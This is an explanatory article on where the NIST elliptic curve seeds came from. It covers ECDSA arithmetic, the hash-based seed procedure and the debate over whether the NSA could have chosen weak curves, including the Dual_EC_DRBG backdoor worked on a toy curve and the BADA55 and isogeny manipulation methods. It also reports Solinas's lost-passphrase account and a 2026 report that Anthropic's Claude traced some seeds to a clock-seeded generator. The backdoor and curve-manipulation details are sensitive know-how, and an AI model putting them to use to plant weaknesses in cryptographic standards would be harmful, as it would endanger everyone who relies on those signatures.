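# How Claude traced the NIST elliptic curve seeds to their origin, and what the finding shows

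## Elliptic curves, seeds and the NIST standard

The NIST elliptic curves are fifteen curves for digital signatures and related cryptographic uses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US federal government, published them in January 2000. Ten of the fifteen come with a seed, a 160-bit number that anyone can use to recompute the curve. NIST got the seeds from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the NSA did not explain how it had arrived at them. Some cryptographers suspected that the NSA had picked seeds that produced curves with a hidden weakness.

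On 16 October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explained where the seeds came from. Anthropic, an AI company, had put the question to an internal research version of its model Claude, which answered it in less than 30 minutes. The employee who posed the problem had not mentioned the long-standing theory that the seeds came from a forgotten passphrase, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Claude found that the seeds of five of the curves were the output of an ordinary pseudorandom number generator started from the computer's clock. Such a generator is a formula that turns a starting value into a long sequence of numbers that look random, so anyone who knows the formula and the starting value can reproduce the sequence. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the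 answer, confirmed the result with his own program, as he reported in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Anthropic presented the finding as the end of an old speculation and told readers that they did not need to do anything.

### What a digital signature does

A digital signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it and whether anyone altered it on the way. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party, so the signer cannot later disown the message. The signer computes the signature from the message and a private key, which the signer never shares, and anyone can check it with the signer's public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2000), which cryptographers usually call FIPS 186-2, introduced the curves and lists electronic mail, funds transfer and software distribution among the intended uses of signatures.

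This works only if the two keys are mathematically linked and nobody can work back from the public key to the private one. The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) gets this one-way relation from the arithmetic of points on a curve.

### The curve, the base point and the order

For the five curves whose seeds matter most here, the NIST prime curves P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521, the equation is

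y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a prime number and "mod p" means that every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by p. So x and y are whole numbers between 0 and p − 1, and the "curve" is really a finite scatter of points. The number in each name is the length of p in bits. For P-256, p is 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ + 2¹⁹² + 2⁹⁶ − 1, a form that makes arithmetic fast on a computer, and efficiency also explains the −3. That leaves the coefficient b, the number that distinguishes one such curve from the others over the same field. The suspicion about the curves is therefore a suspicion about b, as Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, pointed out: for nearly all values of b the curve should be secure, so far as anyone knows, but in principle someone could engineer a bad one.

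There is a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. On an ordinary drawn curve, one draws the line through the two points, finds the third place where it meets the curve, and flips the sign of y there. Modulo p there is no line to draw, but the algebra still works. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography*, NIST's current standard for the curves, give the formulas. For points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) with different x, the slope is λ = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and the sum has

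x = λ² − x₁ − x₂ and y = λ(x₁ − x) − y₁.

Doubling a point uses the slope of the tangent, λ = (3x₁² − 3)/(2y₁), instead of the slope between two points. One extra point, the "point at infinity", serves as zero.

For example, when p = 11 and b = 1, sixteen pairs (x, y) satisfy the equation, and the point at infinity brings the total to seventeen points. Doubling the point G = (0, 1) gives 2G = (5, 1), and adding G again gives 3G = (6, 10). Repeatedly adding G reaches every point on the curve, ending with the point at infinity at 17G, after which the cycle repeats. G is the base point, the fixed starting point that everyone uses. Its order, usually written n, is the number of steps in the cycle, which here is 17.

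The real curves work the same way with much larger numbers. The number of points on a curve modulo p is close to p, differing from p + 1 by at most 2√p. On each NIST prime curve, the number of points is prime, so n equals that number and any point except the point at infinity could serve as the base point. NIST published a sample base point with each curve and told users they could generate their own.

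### Signing, and the discrete logarithm problem

In ECDSA the private key is a secret whole number d between 1 and n − 1, and the public key is the point Q = dG. To sign a message, the signer first hashes it, that is, runs it through a public function that condenses any input to a short number of fixed length. Call the result e. The signer then picks a fresh secret number k, computes the point kG, and takes its x-coordinate modulo n as r. The second half of the signature is

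s = k⁻¹(e + dr) mod n.

The signer keeps d and k secret, so the verifier uses only e, r, s, G and Q to compute the point s⁻¹(eG + rQ). Since Q is dG, this point equals s⁻¹(e + dr)G, which is kG. The verifier then checks that the point's x-coordinate matches r.

A forger who could recover d from Q could sign anything in the owner's name. Computing dG from d is quick even for a 256-bit d, because repeated doubling takes only a few hundred steps. Finding d from G and dG is the discrete logarithm problem. On the toy curve it takes at most sixteen guesses. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) explains that on a well-chosen large curve, the fastest general method known for an ordinary computer is Pollard's rho algorithm, which needs about √n steps. For P-256 that is about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer can carry out. Elliptic curve keys can be much shorter than RSA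 keys because considerably faster attacks exist for factoring, the problem behind the older RSA system.

Nobody has proved that the discrete logarithm problem is hard on elliptic curves. Cryptographers believe it is because decades of attempts to solve it have failed, but this belief is about curves in general, and particular curves can be much weaker.

### Why the standards bodies wanted random curves

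When committees began to write elliptic curve standards in the mid-1990s, mathematicians already knew of one weak class of curves. They had shown in 1990 that on "supersingular" curves an attacker can convert the discrete logarithm problem into an easier one about ordinary numbers. In 1997 the public learned that several researchers had independently found a second weak class, curves with exactly p points, on which the problem has a very fast solution. Both classes are easy to recognise and avoid, but according to Koblitz and Menezes, committee members worried that there might be a third that nobody had yet found.

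The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) committee responsible for the ECDSA standard, X9.62, decided to include randomly generated curves. It reasoned that a future attack would probably exploit a rare special property, which a random curve was unlikely to have. But checking that a random curve avoids even the known attacks requires counting its points, which was still very difficult in 1997 for curves of this size. An NSA representative on the committee offered to provide suitable curves. A claimed point count can be checked quickly and with certainty, so the committee did not have to trust the agency's counts.

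NIST then included the curves in FIPS 186-2, issued on 27 January 2000. The standard approved ECDSA by reference to the ANSI document and recommended fifteen curves for federal use, three at each of five security levels. Five were the prime curves. Another five, the "B-curves" B-163 to B-571, also come from seeds but are defined over binary fields, whose elements are strings of bits. The last five, the Koblitz curves K-163 to K-571, are special binary curves chosen for speed, and they need no seed.

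These are the five prime curves with the seeds that NIST printed. The security level is the length in bits of the secret key that would make conventional encryption about as hard to break. The last column gives each curve's status in the 2023 standard of Chen and colleagues.

| Curve | Security level | Seed (hexadecimal) | Status in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 80 | 3045AE6F C8422F64 ED579528 D38120EA E12196D5 | old data only |
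| P-224 | 112 | BD713447 99D5C7FC DC45B59F A3B9AB8F 6A948BC5 | approved |
| P-256 | 128 | C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90 | approved |
| P-384 | 192 | A335926A A319A27A 1D00896A 6773A482 7ACDAC73 | approved |
| P-521 | 256 | D09E8800 291CB853 96CC6717 393284AA A0DA64BA | approved |

NIST (2019) proposed deprecating the binary curves because industry rarely used them, and the 2023 standard deprecated them.

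P-256 is the curve an ordinary computer user is most likely to depend on. Many websites prove their identity to a browser with a P-256 signature. ECDSA in general protects online banking and encrypted messaging, according to TWiT's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026). US agencies may use P-256 for signatures and for agreeing on encryption keys. In 2005 the NSA announced Suite B, a set of algorithms that could protect classified government communications. Suite B included P-256 and P-384, but the NSA dropped P-256 in 2015.

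### From a seed to a curve

If the NSA had just handed over five values of b, the committee would have had no way of knowing whether they were random. So the ANSI procedure requires the designer to derive b from a seed using SHA-1, a standard hash function with a 160-bit output. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen SHA-1 output. NIST printed the procedure in an appendix to the 2000 standard. For P-256, the procedure is as follows.

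1. Choose an arbitrary 160-bit string as the seed. For P-256 it is C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90.
2. Hash the seed with SHA-1 and keep the last 95 bits of the output.
3. Add 1 to the seed, so that it ends in 7E91, and hash it again. Keep all 160 bits and write them after the 95 bits from the first hash. The result is a 255-bit number, c. (One hash is too short for a 256-bit curve. The two longest curves need further hashes, of the seed plus 2 and so on.)
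4. If c is 0, or if 4c + 27 is divisible by p, go back to step 1. This excludes equations whose curve has a degenerate point, where the addition rule breaks down.
5. Find a b such that b²c ≡ −27 (mod p), that is, such that b²c and −27 leave the same remainder on division by p.
6. Count the points on the curve y² = x³ − 3x + b. If the count is unsuitable, go back to step 1 with a new seed.

The −27 in step 5 is the cube of −3. In general, the coefficients of a curve y² = x³ + ax + b must satisfy b²c ≡ a³, and the designers had already fixed a at −3. For a given c, the equation has either two solutions for b, which differ only in sign, or none, in which case the designer needs another seed.

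Most of the work is in step 6. The number of points on a NIST prime curve has to be prime, and most curves fail that test, so a designer should expect to try many seeds before finding one that passes. The count must also differ from p, which rules out the weak class of 1997. A third test guards against the attack of 1990 and related attacks on other curves. An attacker can always move the problem from the curve into a finite field with pᵏ elements, where k is the smallest positive whole number for which n divides pᵏ − 1. If k is small, the faster methods that work in that field become a threat. Chen and colleagues require k to be at least 1,024, and on the NIST curves it is vastly larger, close to n.

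Checking a finished curve is far easier than making one. A sceptic takes the printed seed, repeats the two hashes to get c, and confirms that b²c ≡ −27 (mod p) for the printed b, which for P-256 begins 5AC635D8. A modern computer does this in an instant. Curves that pass are what cryptographers call verifiably random. (NIST's own word for them is "pseudo-random", which has nothing to do with the pseudorandom number generator that later turned up behind the seeds.)

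The phrase overstates what the check shows. Repeating the hashes confirms that b came from this seed, so the designer did not start with a convenient b and invent a seed to match. But step 1 of the procedure requires only an "arbitrary" string, so a designer who knew of a secret class of weak curves could have kept trying seeds until one produced a curve in that class.

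## The case that the NSA could have chosen weak curves

The cryptographer Michael Scott described this kind of search in an online posting in 1999, shortly after NIST announced the curves. He supposed that one curve in a million has an exploitable structure that only "they" know about. "They" could then generate a million random seeds, keep one that gives such a curve, and get everyone to use it. Scott assumed that the agency had far more computing power than outsiders, so it might even be able to try a billion seeds. He would have taken the coefficients from the digits of π, and he ended by asking whether "they" wanted to be distrusted.

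Bernstein and Lange (2024), in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*, quote Scott's posting and defend the suspicion at length. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange are cryptographers, and Bernstein designed Curve25519, a rival to the NIST curves. With the agency's motive added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Public researchers have missed an attack that works on a small fraction of the curves they consider safe.
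2. The NSA knew of this attack by about 1997, when it generated the curves.
3. It had the computing power to try seeds until one gave a vulnerable curve.
4. It was willing to put a weakness into a public standard so that it could break other people's cryptography.
5. Publishing the seed would not give the search away.

Nobody has shown that any NIST curve belongs to a class of weak curves. The attack is hypothetical, and the argument is about what the NSA could have done with it.

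### Searching through seeds

The ANSI standard said that the hash check "serves as proof" that the designer generated the parameters at random. Bernstein and Lange reply that no such proof exists. The NSA also did not explain where the seeds came from. A convincing explanation would have left the agency few seeds to choose from. Without one, the NSA could have tried any number of 160-bit strings and kept one that produced a weak curve.

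In *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016), Bernstein and Lange gave NIST a formula for the chance of finding a weak curve. If a fraction ε of acceptable curves is secretly weak, a designer who can choose among N of them finds at least one weak curve with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is roughly Nε when Nε is small. With Scott's numbers (a million curves and a one-in-a-million weakness), the chance is about 63 percent.

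Finding a million acceptable curves takes the most computation, because each must have a prime number of points. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) counted the points on a million curves over the field of P-224 and found that about 1 in 270 qualified. Point counting was slow in the 1990s, but perhaps faster than the committee thought. Bernstein and Lange cite a 1998 paper by Tetsuya Izu and three colleagues, who processed 3,569 curves of about 240 bits in 52 hours on one ordinary PC and found sixteen of prime order. At that rate, a thousand PCs would have produced a million prime-order curves in four and a half months, which an intelligence agency could have afforded. Producing Scott's billion in the same time would have taken a million PCs.

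It is harder to judge whether the NSA knew an attack that nobody else did. Koblitz and Menezes recount one suggestive precedent. In 1993 the NSA proposed a hash function called SHA, and two years later it changed the function slightly without saying why. About a decade later, academic researchers found a fast way to produce two inputs with the same output under the original version. The changed version, SHA-1, resisted their attack. Koblitz and Menezes think it likely that the NSA had found the attack first. So the agency was probably years ahead of the public on at least one problem, although in that case it used its lead to repair a standard.

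The weakness would also have to be common enough to find. One weak class that mathematicians discovered in the 1990s, the curves with exactly p points, makes up less than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of all curves at the size of P-224, so no search through seeds would ever find one. Other known attacks work on far more curves. Bernstein and colleagues studied "twist attacks", which exploit software that fails to check whether an incoming point lies on the right curve. They estimated that if the designer took no precautions, such an attack would be practical, at about 2⁵⁰ operations, against roughly 1 in 100 curves of 256 bits and 1 in 800 million of 521 bits. They concluded from this range that a secret weakness might have almost any frequency. That seems fair up to a point, but twist attacks depend on a software mistake, while the suspected weakness would make the discrete logarithm problem itself easier.

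Koblitz and Menezes object that outsiders would have noticed a class of weak curves large enough for this purpose. Bernstein and Lange do not see why the size of the class should matter. They write that researchers find weak curves by studying possible lines of attack, and that most of the people with the right knowledge have been busy with other topics.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the Snowden disclosures

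People suspected the NSA of sabotaging signature standards before the curves existed. In the early 1990s, NIST proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an earlier NSA design, and supporters of the competing RSA system campaigned against it under the slogan "No Back Door". They had no evidence, and nobody has since found a way to put a backdoor in DSA. In 2005 Brainpool, a German consortium that designed its own curves, called the unexplained NIST seeds a "major issue". In a May 2013 talk, Bernstein and Lange again raised the possibility of a search through a billion curves.

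A few months later, evidence emerged that the NSA was willing to do such things. On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that, according to documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, the agency had put a backdoor in a standard random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator). Programs use such generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys.

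The standard for Dual_EC_DRBG fixed two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and did not explain where they came from. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ, then replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP. An observer who sees the output can guess the few missing bits and reconstruct sQ, but should not be able to get from sQ to sP without knowing how P and Q are related. Whoever picked the points might know this, because a designer can choose P and a secret number k and then publish Q = kP. The designer can then divide sQ by k to get sP, which reveals the generator's next secret number and all its later output.

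The toy curve with seventeen points, y² = x³ − 3x + 1 modulo 11, illustrates this. Let P = (0, 1) and k = 2, so that Q = (5, 1), and suppose that the secret s is 3. The generator computes 3Q = (8, 7) and outputs 8. On this curve, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, since 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. The designer multiplies (8, 7) by 9 and gets 3P = (6, 10), whose first coordinate, 6, is the next secret number. On a full-sized curve, everyone else would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem to find k.

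Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, had pointed out this possibility at a conference in 2007. It had seemed odd for the NSA to bother, because the generator was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives in the same standard and hardly anyone had a reason to use it. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had secretly paid the company RSA ten million dollars to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its BSAFE software toolkit. RSA did not deny the payment but said it would never take a bribe to weaken its customers' protection. Koblitz and Menezes note that although the standard let users generate their own points, a product could get federal validation only if it used the NSA's points. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

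As with the curves, the NSA supplied unexplained numbers for an elliptic curve standard, and here it apparently had a secret reason for choosing them. The security writer Bruce Schneier warned that elliptic curve systems have "constants that the NSA influences when they can", and suggested that people might stop using such systems.

Dual EC is strong evidence about the NSA's character but much weaker evidence about the curves, because the trick does not carry over. ECDSA uses one published point, the base point, and a designer gains nothing by choosing it cleverly. Someone who could compute discrete logarithms to the base of one special point W could also compute them to any base point G, by dividing the logarithm of Q to the base W by the logarithm of G to the base W. A backdoor in a NIST curve would have to be in the coefficient b, and there is no demonstration for b comparable to the one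 Shumow and Ferguson gave for Dual EC.

Koblitz and Menezes saw no noticeable decline in the use of elliptic curves after 2013. When Valsorda offered his bounty for the seeds in 2023, he found that the people who still feared deliberately weak curves were mostly outside the field.

### Rigidity and the BADA55 curves

In October 2013 Bernstein and Lange launched SafeCurves, a website that rates curves against a list of safety criteria. One criterion, "rigidity", limits how much unexplained choice the designer had. It guards against unpublished attacks, because a designer who could not choose among many curves would end up with a rare weakness only by bad luck. The designer's choice can be measured in bits of freedom, the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. An unexplained 160-bit seed leaves up to 160 bits of freedom, so SafeCurves classed the NIST curves as "manipulatable".

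Brainpool had tried to solve the problem by taking its seeds from the digits of π and e. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers" because a designer cannot alter them. SafeCurves accepted the Brainpool curves as rigid, but Bernstein and Lange still asked why Brainpool had used π and e rather than √2 and √3, and why it had chosen that particular hash function.

With six co-authors, they set out to measure how much room such choices leave. Their paper, *How to manipulate curve standards*, first posted in July 2014, is a satirical guide for a saboteur named Jerry, who secretly knows how to break a fraction ε of all apparently safe curves and wants to get one of them into a standard. The researchers had no real weakness to work with, so they used a harmless stand-in. They counted a curve as "weak" if a coefficient contained the hexadecimal string BADA55, which resembles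 the word "badass".

In one experiment, Jerry hashes one seed after another and keeps the first that gives an acceptable curve whose coefficient b starts with BADA55EC. These eight hexadecimal digits occur by chance once in 2³² tries. The curve and its "twist", a companion curve, must also both have prime order, which is true for only about one curve in 2¹⁵. The search should therefore take about 2⁴⁷ hashes. For a 256-bit curve, it took 7 hours on 41 graphics cards. Searches at the sizes of P-224 and P-384 also found examples.

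The finished curve passes the same kind of hash check as P-256. But the speed of the search is weak evidence of what the NSA could have done. The search ran on graphics cards from the 2010s, used a hashing procedure chosen to suit them, and only had to recognise a string of digits, which takes almost no computation. Testing for a real weakness might take a lot.

The more surprising experiment took away the seed. Here Jerry has to start from a respectable mathematical constant and publish a complete recipe, and the curve is the first acceptable one that the recipe produces. Jerry's only freedom is in the recipe. Bernstein and colleagues listed options that they thought the public would accept without complaint:

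| Choice in the recipe | Options |
|---|---|
| Constant, such as π, e, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | about 34 |
| How to read bits off the constant | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
| Length and byte order of the hash input | 12 |
| How to derive the inputs for the two coefficients | 8 |

These seemingly minor choices multiply to about 880,000 recipes, or close to 20 bits of freedom. This time the researchers used the string BADA55 anywhere in the first coefficient as the stand-in for a weakness. It appears about once in 2¹⁷ tries, and quite a few recipes produced it. The researchers picked one based on cos(1) and presented it, with mock seriousness, as an improvement on Brainpool's. They then published a second curve with the same string, based on e, to show that they had chosen the string in advance.

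They also found that none of Brainpool's standard curves below 512 bits came from the procedure in Brainpool's own standard. A later Brainpool document gives a procedure that produces them. They found no sign that anyone had noticed the mismatch, so perhaps few people run the checks that "verifiable" curves make possible.

Explaining every number does not make a curve rigid if the designer could have explained a million other numbers equally well. Bernstein and Lange now estimate that there are more than a billion Brainpool-like curves and say that SafeCurves should perhaps stop accepting them. The rule behind curves like Bernstein's own is to take the fastest curve that meets stated security requirements. Different ways of stating those requirements still allow hundreds of curves, but a designer who needs a one-in-a-million weakness is unlikely to find it among so few.

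### The 2017 technique

In 2015 Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that a plain search through seeds works only if weak curves are fairly common, which at the size of P-256 means there must be a huge number of them. If one acceptable curve in 2⁴⁰ were weak, there would be about 2²⁰⁹ weak curves, and they doubted that the NSA could have known of so large a class when nobody else did. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described to them a method that would need only a vastly smaller class.

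The argument relies on isogenies, which are maps from one curve to another that respect the addition of points. Two curves over the same field have an isogeny between them exactly when they have the same number of points. Someone with an efficient isogeny from a published curve to a weak one can map the base point G and a public key dG to the weak curve and find d there. The isogeny does not change d, so the same d is the private key on the published curve. This attack works even if the published curve is not itself in the weak class.

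As Koblitz and Menezes report it, the NSA could have proceeded like this for P-256:

1. Generate many curves from seeds in the normal way, and generate as many again from the secret weak class.
2. Count the points on each curve and keep those with a prime number.
3. Look for a seeded curve and a weak curve with the same number of points.
4. Take a random walk from each of the two, moving from curve to curve by isogenies, until the walks meet. The two paths together link the seeded curve to the weak one.
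5. Publish the seed.

We can expect about one match in step 3. The number of points on a 256-bit curve lies in a range that contains about 2¹²² primes, and 2⁶¹ prime-order curves on each side give 2⁶¹ × 2⁶¹ = 2¹²² pairs to compare. The NSA would therefore have had to know 2⁶¹ weak prime-order curves, each with a different order. Such curves would make up only about one in 2¹⁹⁶ of all curves over the field, so a plain search through seeds would never find one.

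The other figure people quote, 2⁷⁰, counts all the curves the NSA would have had to go through. Only about one curve in 2⁸ has prime order, so getting 2⁶¹ prime-order curves from the weak class and another 2⁶¹ from seeds takes about 2⁶⁹ curves of each kind. Valsorda describes the technique as using "70 bits of freedom in selection of the seed", which is slightly too many, because only half of the 2⁷⁰ curves come from seeds. He thinks the October 2026 finding rules the technique out.

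Bernstein and Lange say that the method would work even for a backdoor that only its owner can use. Each weak curve would then come from its own secret key, much as Q comes from k in Dual_EC_DRBG, and the NSA would not have to worry that Russian or Chinese mathematicians would discover the weakness. Like the plain search, the method needs a supply of weak curves, and nobody has shown that such a supply exists.

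Koblitz and Menezes conceded that they had overstated the technical difficulty. But they estimated that the computation would take at least 2⁸⁶ bit operations for P-256, which they thought was almost certainly beyond the NSA in 1997, and they considered P-384 even further out of reach. Bernstein and Lange disagree about P-256. They estimate from the published specifications of Intel's 1997 chips that enough of them to do 2⁸⁶ bit operations in a year would have cost about 10 percent of the NSA's budget. They allow that the agency may not have had a year. If it was answering an unforeseeable request from the committee, it would have had to finish the whole computation in the months the committee gave it.

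## The case that the curves were sound, and the lost passphrase

Few of the cryptographers who worked with the NIST curves thought that the NSA had put a backdoor in them. In October 2023 Thomas Ptacek, a host of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023), asked his two co-hosts and their guest Steve Weis whether they knew any serious cryptographer who believed the curves had one. None of them did, though Weis knew some believers whose opinions he would not take seriously.

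Four people from the same professional circle are a small sample, and in the same episode Ptacek admitted that he had once dismissed the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor as a conspiracy theory too. But Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that most researchers had already trusted the curves. Even Bernstein and Lange argue only that the NSA could have manipulated the curves.

Practitioners usually cited the argument in section 3.1 of Koblitz and Menezes's paper. Neal Koblitz was one of the two inventors of elliptic curve cryptography in the 1980s. Alfred Menezes, according to Weis, was chairing the ANSI committee when it received the seeds. Both knew the history at first hand, though neither was disinterested.

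### How many weak curves the NSA would have needed

Koblitz and Menezes work through an example for P-256:

1. SHA-1 kept the NSA from starting with a weak curve and working back to a seed, so the agency would have had to try seeds and see what came out.
2. There are about 2²⁵⁷ essentially different curves over the field of P-256, and about one in 2⁸ has a prime number of points. That leaves about 2²⁴⁹ curves that everyone would have considered acceptable.
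3. Suppose the NSA could try 2⁴⁸ seeds, or about 280 trillion. About 2⁴⁰ of them would give an acceptable curve.
4. To expect a weak curve among these, the NSA would have needed a weakness that affects at least one acceptable curve in 2⁴⁰. The weak class would then contain about 2²⁰⁹ curves.
5. The NSA would have had to know about this class by 1997, and every outside researcher would have had to miss it ever since.

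Koblitz and Menezes thought the last step highly unlikely. Mathematicians had found no new weak class of curves over prime fields between 1997 and 2018, when the two last revised their paper.

The example assumes that the NSA had enormous computing power. At the speed that Izu and his colleagues reported in 1998, one PC would have needed about 470 million years to go through 2⁴⁸ seeds. This part of the argument is more convincing if the NSA had less computing power, because a smaller search would have required an even larger class of weak curves. If the agency could examine only Scott's billion acceptable curves, about 2²¹⁹ curves would have to be weak.

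The argument's weakest step is from the size of the class to the claim that somebody would have noticed it. A class of 2²⁰⁹ curves contains only about one acceptable curve in a trillion, so a researcher who looked at random curves would almost never meet one, and would not recognise it without already knowing the attack. Bernstein and Lange point out that the classes researchers already know how to break range from the tiny class of curves with exactly p points to the very common curves whose number of points splits into small primes. I find it plausible that a property shared by 2²⁰⁹ curves is probably fairly simple, and so one that mathematicians would be likely to try, but nobody has shown this.

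The cryptographer Matthew Green drew a more alarming conclusion in a blog post, which *Abandoning ECC* (Tao Effect, 2015) quoted on a mailing list about curves. He wrote that a weak class this large would call into question the decision to use elliptic curves at all. This goes too far as a claim about the odds, because a fresh random curve chosen to replace P-256 would have about one chance in a trillion of being in the class. It makes more sense as a worry about how little cryptographers would understand their own curves if such a class existed.

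The calculation also assumes a plain search through seeds. After Bernstein and Lange described their isogeny technique, which needs only 2⁶¹ weak curves, Koblitz and Menezes had to rely more on the resources such an attack would have required in 1997 and on whether the NSA would have wanted to try it.

### Whether the NSA would have wanted weak curves

If the NSA could find a weak class of curves, so could others, and they could exploit it too unless doing so required a secret key, as it did with Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA's own Suite B relied on P-256 and P-384 to protect American communications classified up to Top Secret. Koblitz and Menezes find it far-fetched that the agency would have staked its own government's secrets on nobody else finding the flaw for decades.

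They also describe how openly the NSA backed elliptic curves. At an ANSI meeting in December 1995, supporters of RSA were casting doubt on the curves when the NSA's representative, who would normally have said almost nothing, left to make a phone call. He came back with permission to announce that the NSA considered them secure enough for all US government agencies, including the Federal Reserve. In 2003 the NSA paid the company Certicom $25 million to license 26 patents on elliptic curves. Some people found this enthusiasm suspicious. It is hard to use as evidence for either side, since an agency with a secret attack would also have wanted people to adopt the curves.

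Koblitz and Menezes put more weight on who made the curves. The Information Assurance Directorate, the defensive arm of the NSA, did the work while Mike Jacobs ran it and Brian Snow was its technical director. Nothing in the reports on the Snowden documents suggests that these two or their researchers weakened a standard. After the attacks of September 2001, power within the agency shifted to the side that intercepts communications. In 2002 Jacobs retired and Snow moved to a post with little influence. Most of what Snowden revealed, including the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor, happened after this shift, so Koblitz and Menezes call it "ahistorical" to assume that the NSA behaved the same way in the 1990s.

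Ptacek pointed out on the podcast that in the 1990s the NSA was promoting the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a built-in way for the government to recover the keys. He said a backdoor in a new curve standard would have been an obvious idea to such an agency. I think this seriously weakens the historical argument, though the Clipper chip was proposed openly and a weak curve would have been secret. Koblitz and Menezes also warn that some of the facts and opinions in their paper come from people who wished to remain anonymous.

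Unusually, Filippo Valsorda found the Dual_EC_DRBG affair reassuring. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he wrote that the design "stuck out like a sore thumb" and that the NSA had to pay to get it into software. He took this as a sign that the agency was "kinda bad at backdoors". But any backdoor the NSA had hidden well would still be unknown, so it could not be counted as evidence against his view.

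Koblitz and Menezes saw no plausible reason to mistrust the NIST curves but preferred newer ones. Some of these were faster, and switching would "keep everybody happy".

### What Jerry Solinas remembered

None of this explained where the seeds came from. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had supplied them, was the person to ask. In 1997 he had become the first NSA employee to present a paper at a major public cryptography conference.

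In July 2014, after Bernstein, Lange and their co-authors posted their satire about a saboteur called Jerry, Solinas sent Bernstein a friendly email with the subject line "Greetings from evil Jerry". He wrote that he had enjoyed the paper and could now cross becoming "an evil Internet meme" off his bucket list. Bernstein and Lange published the correspondence in 2024.

That September, Bernstein asked where the seeds had come from. Solinas replied that "we" had made all of them by hashing a humorous message, and that he thought the hash was SHA-1. He and his colleagues could no longer remember the exact message or how they had hashed it. He added that this was a pity, because the details would have proved their innocence.

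Bernstein wrote again in June 2015. He had heard from someone else that the message was something like "Jerry will get a raise", and he offered computer time to look for it. He asked for similar examples and for how the NSA got from one seed to the next. The NSA needed a way to do this because most seeds do not give a usable curve. It could have added a counter to the message and raised it by one each time, or hashed the previous hash.

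Solinas believed that there had been a counter. He remembered the gist of the message as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", or perhaps a boast that the two of them ruled. Bob was Bob Reiter, who had written the code and did not remember the details either. Solinas wrote that they "really didn't think it would ever matter", and they had not managed to find any archives from the time.

The story was believable partly because it was unflattering. The ANSI procedure accepted any string as a seed, so a joke would have worked. Other people involved with the standard had joked too. Several example seeds in the ANSI document contain the name of Minghua Qu, a cryptographer at Certicom, in ASCII. Weis thought these seeds didn't fit well with a theory of careful sabotage. Ptacek replied that even a designer who uses a name has plenty of choices, such as where to put it and how to abbreviate it.

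Weis also saw a hint in the seeds' length of 160 bits, which is the length of a SHA-1 output. The hint is weak because NIST's published procedure calls for a 160-bit seed, so the NSA's seeds would have had this length wherever they came from.

Bernstein and Lange noticed that Solinas's account contradicted what the standards bodies had told the public. SEC 2, an industry standard from 2000 that copied the curves, said that the designer had repeatedly selected a random seed. If Solinas was right, the seeds came from a joke followed by a counter, which is not random in any usual sense.

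### Weis's inquiry

For years the story was only a rumour. Weis had sent freedom of information requests to NIST and the NSA about five years before the podcast. NIST told him it had no documentation, and the NSA replied once and then stopped answering. In 2023, after another online argument about the curves, he began emailing people who might know and published what he learned in an article on the origins of the seeds.

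Weis got written confirmation that Solinas had given the seeds to the ANSI committee, but that did not establish who had generated them or how. Solinas had died earlier that year, so Weis could not ask him.

Weis heard the passphrase story from four people, including two former NSA employees and someone who had worked on internet standards. None would let him use their name, and the standards veteran did not want to embarrass Solinas. Their versions varied. In the one that Valsorda quotes from Weis's article, the passphrase was something like "Jerry deserves a raise", and Solinas lost it when he got a new or upgraded computer. He later tried every similar phrase he could think of. Another informant remembered two names and a counter, which agrees better with the emails.

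Four people told roughly the same story, but none of them claimed to have seen the message. As far as anyone could tell, they were all repeating what Solinas had said, so their agreement could show that he told the story consistently but not that it was true.

Weis believed the story, although he thought losing the phrase was sloppier than one would expect of the NSA. He would have been satisfied if someone who had been there had told the story under their own name. He also thought it would have helped if Bernstein and Lange, who had mentioned in comments to NIST that they had heard it, had drawn more attention to it while Solinas was alive to vouch for it.

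### The search for the sentence

A searcher can't run SHA-1 backwards to recover a sentence from its hash, but can test guesses by adding a counter to a possible sentence, hashing the result and comparing it with the published seeds. People who crack passwords routinely test guesses this way, using programs that generate huge numbers of variations on a likely phrase.

The counter was a small part of the problem. Valsorda estimated a 99 percent chance of reaching a usable curve within about 1,175 tries for P-256 and about 2,400 for P-521. The wording and format were much harder to guess. The sentence might end with a full stop, a line break or neither, and the counter might be in decimal or binary, with or without leading zeros. The NSA could have used one sentence for all the curves or a different one for each.

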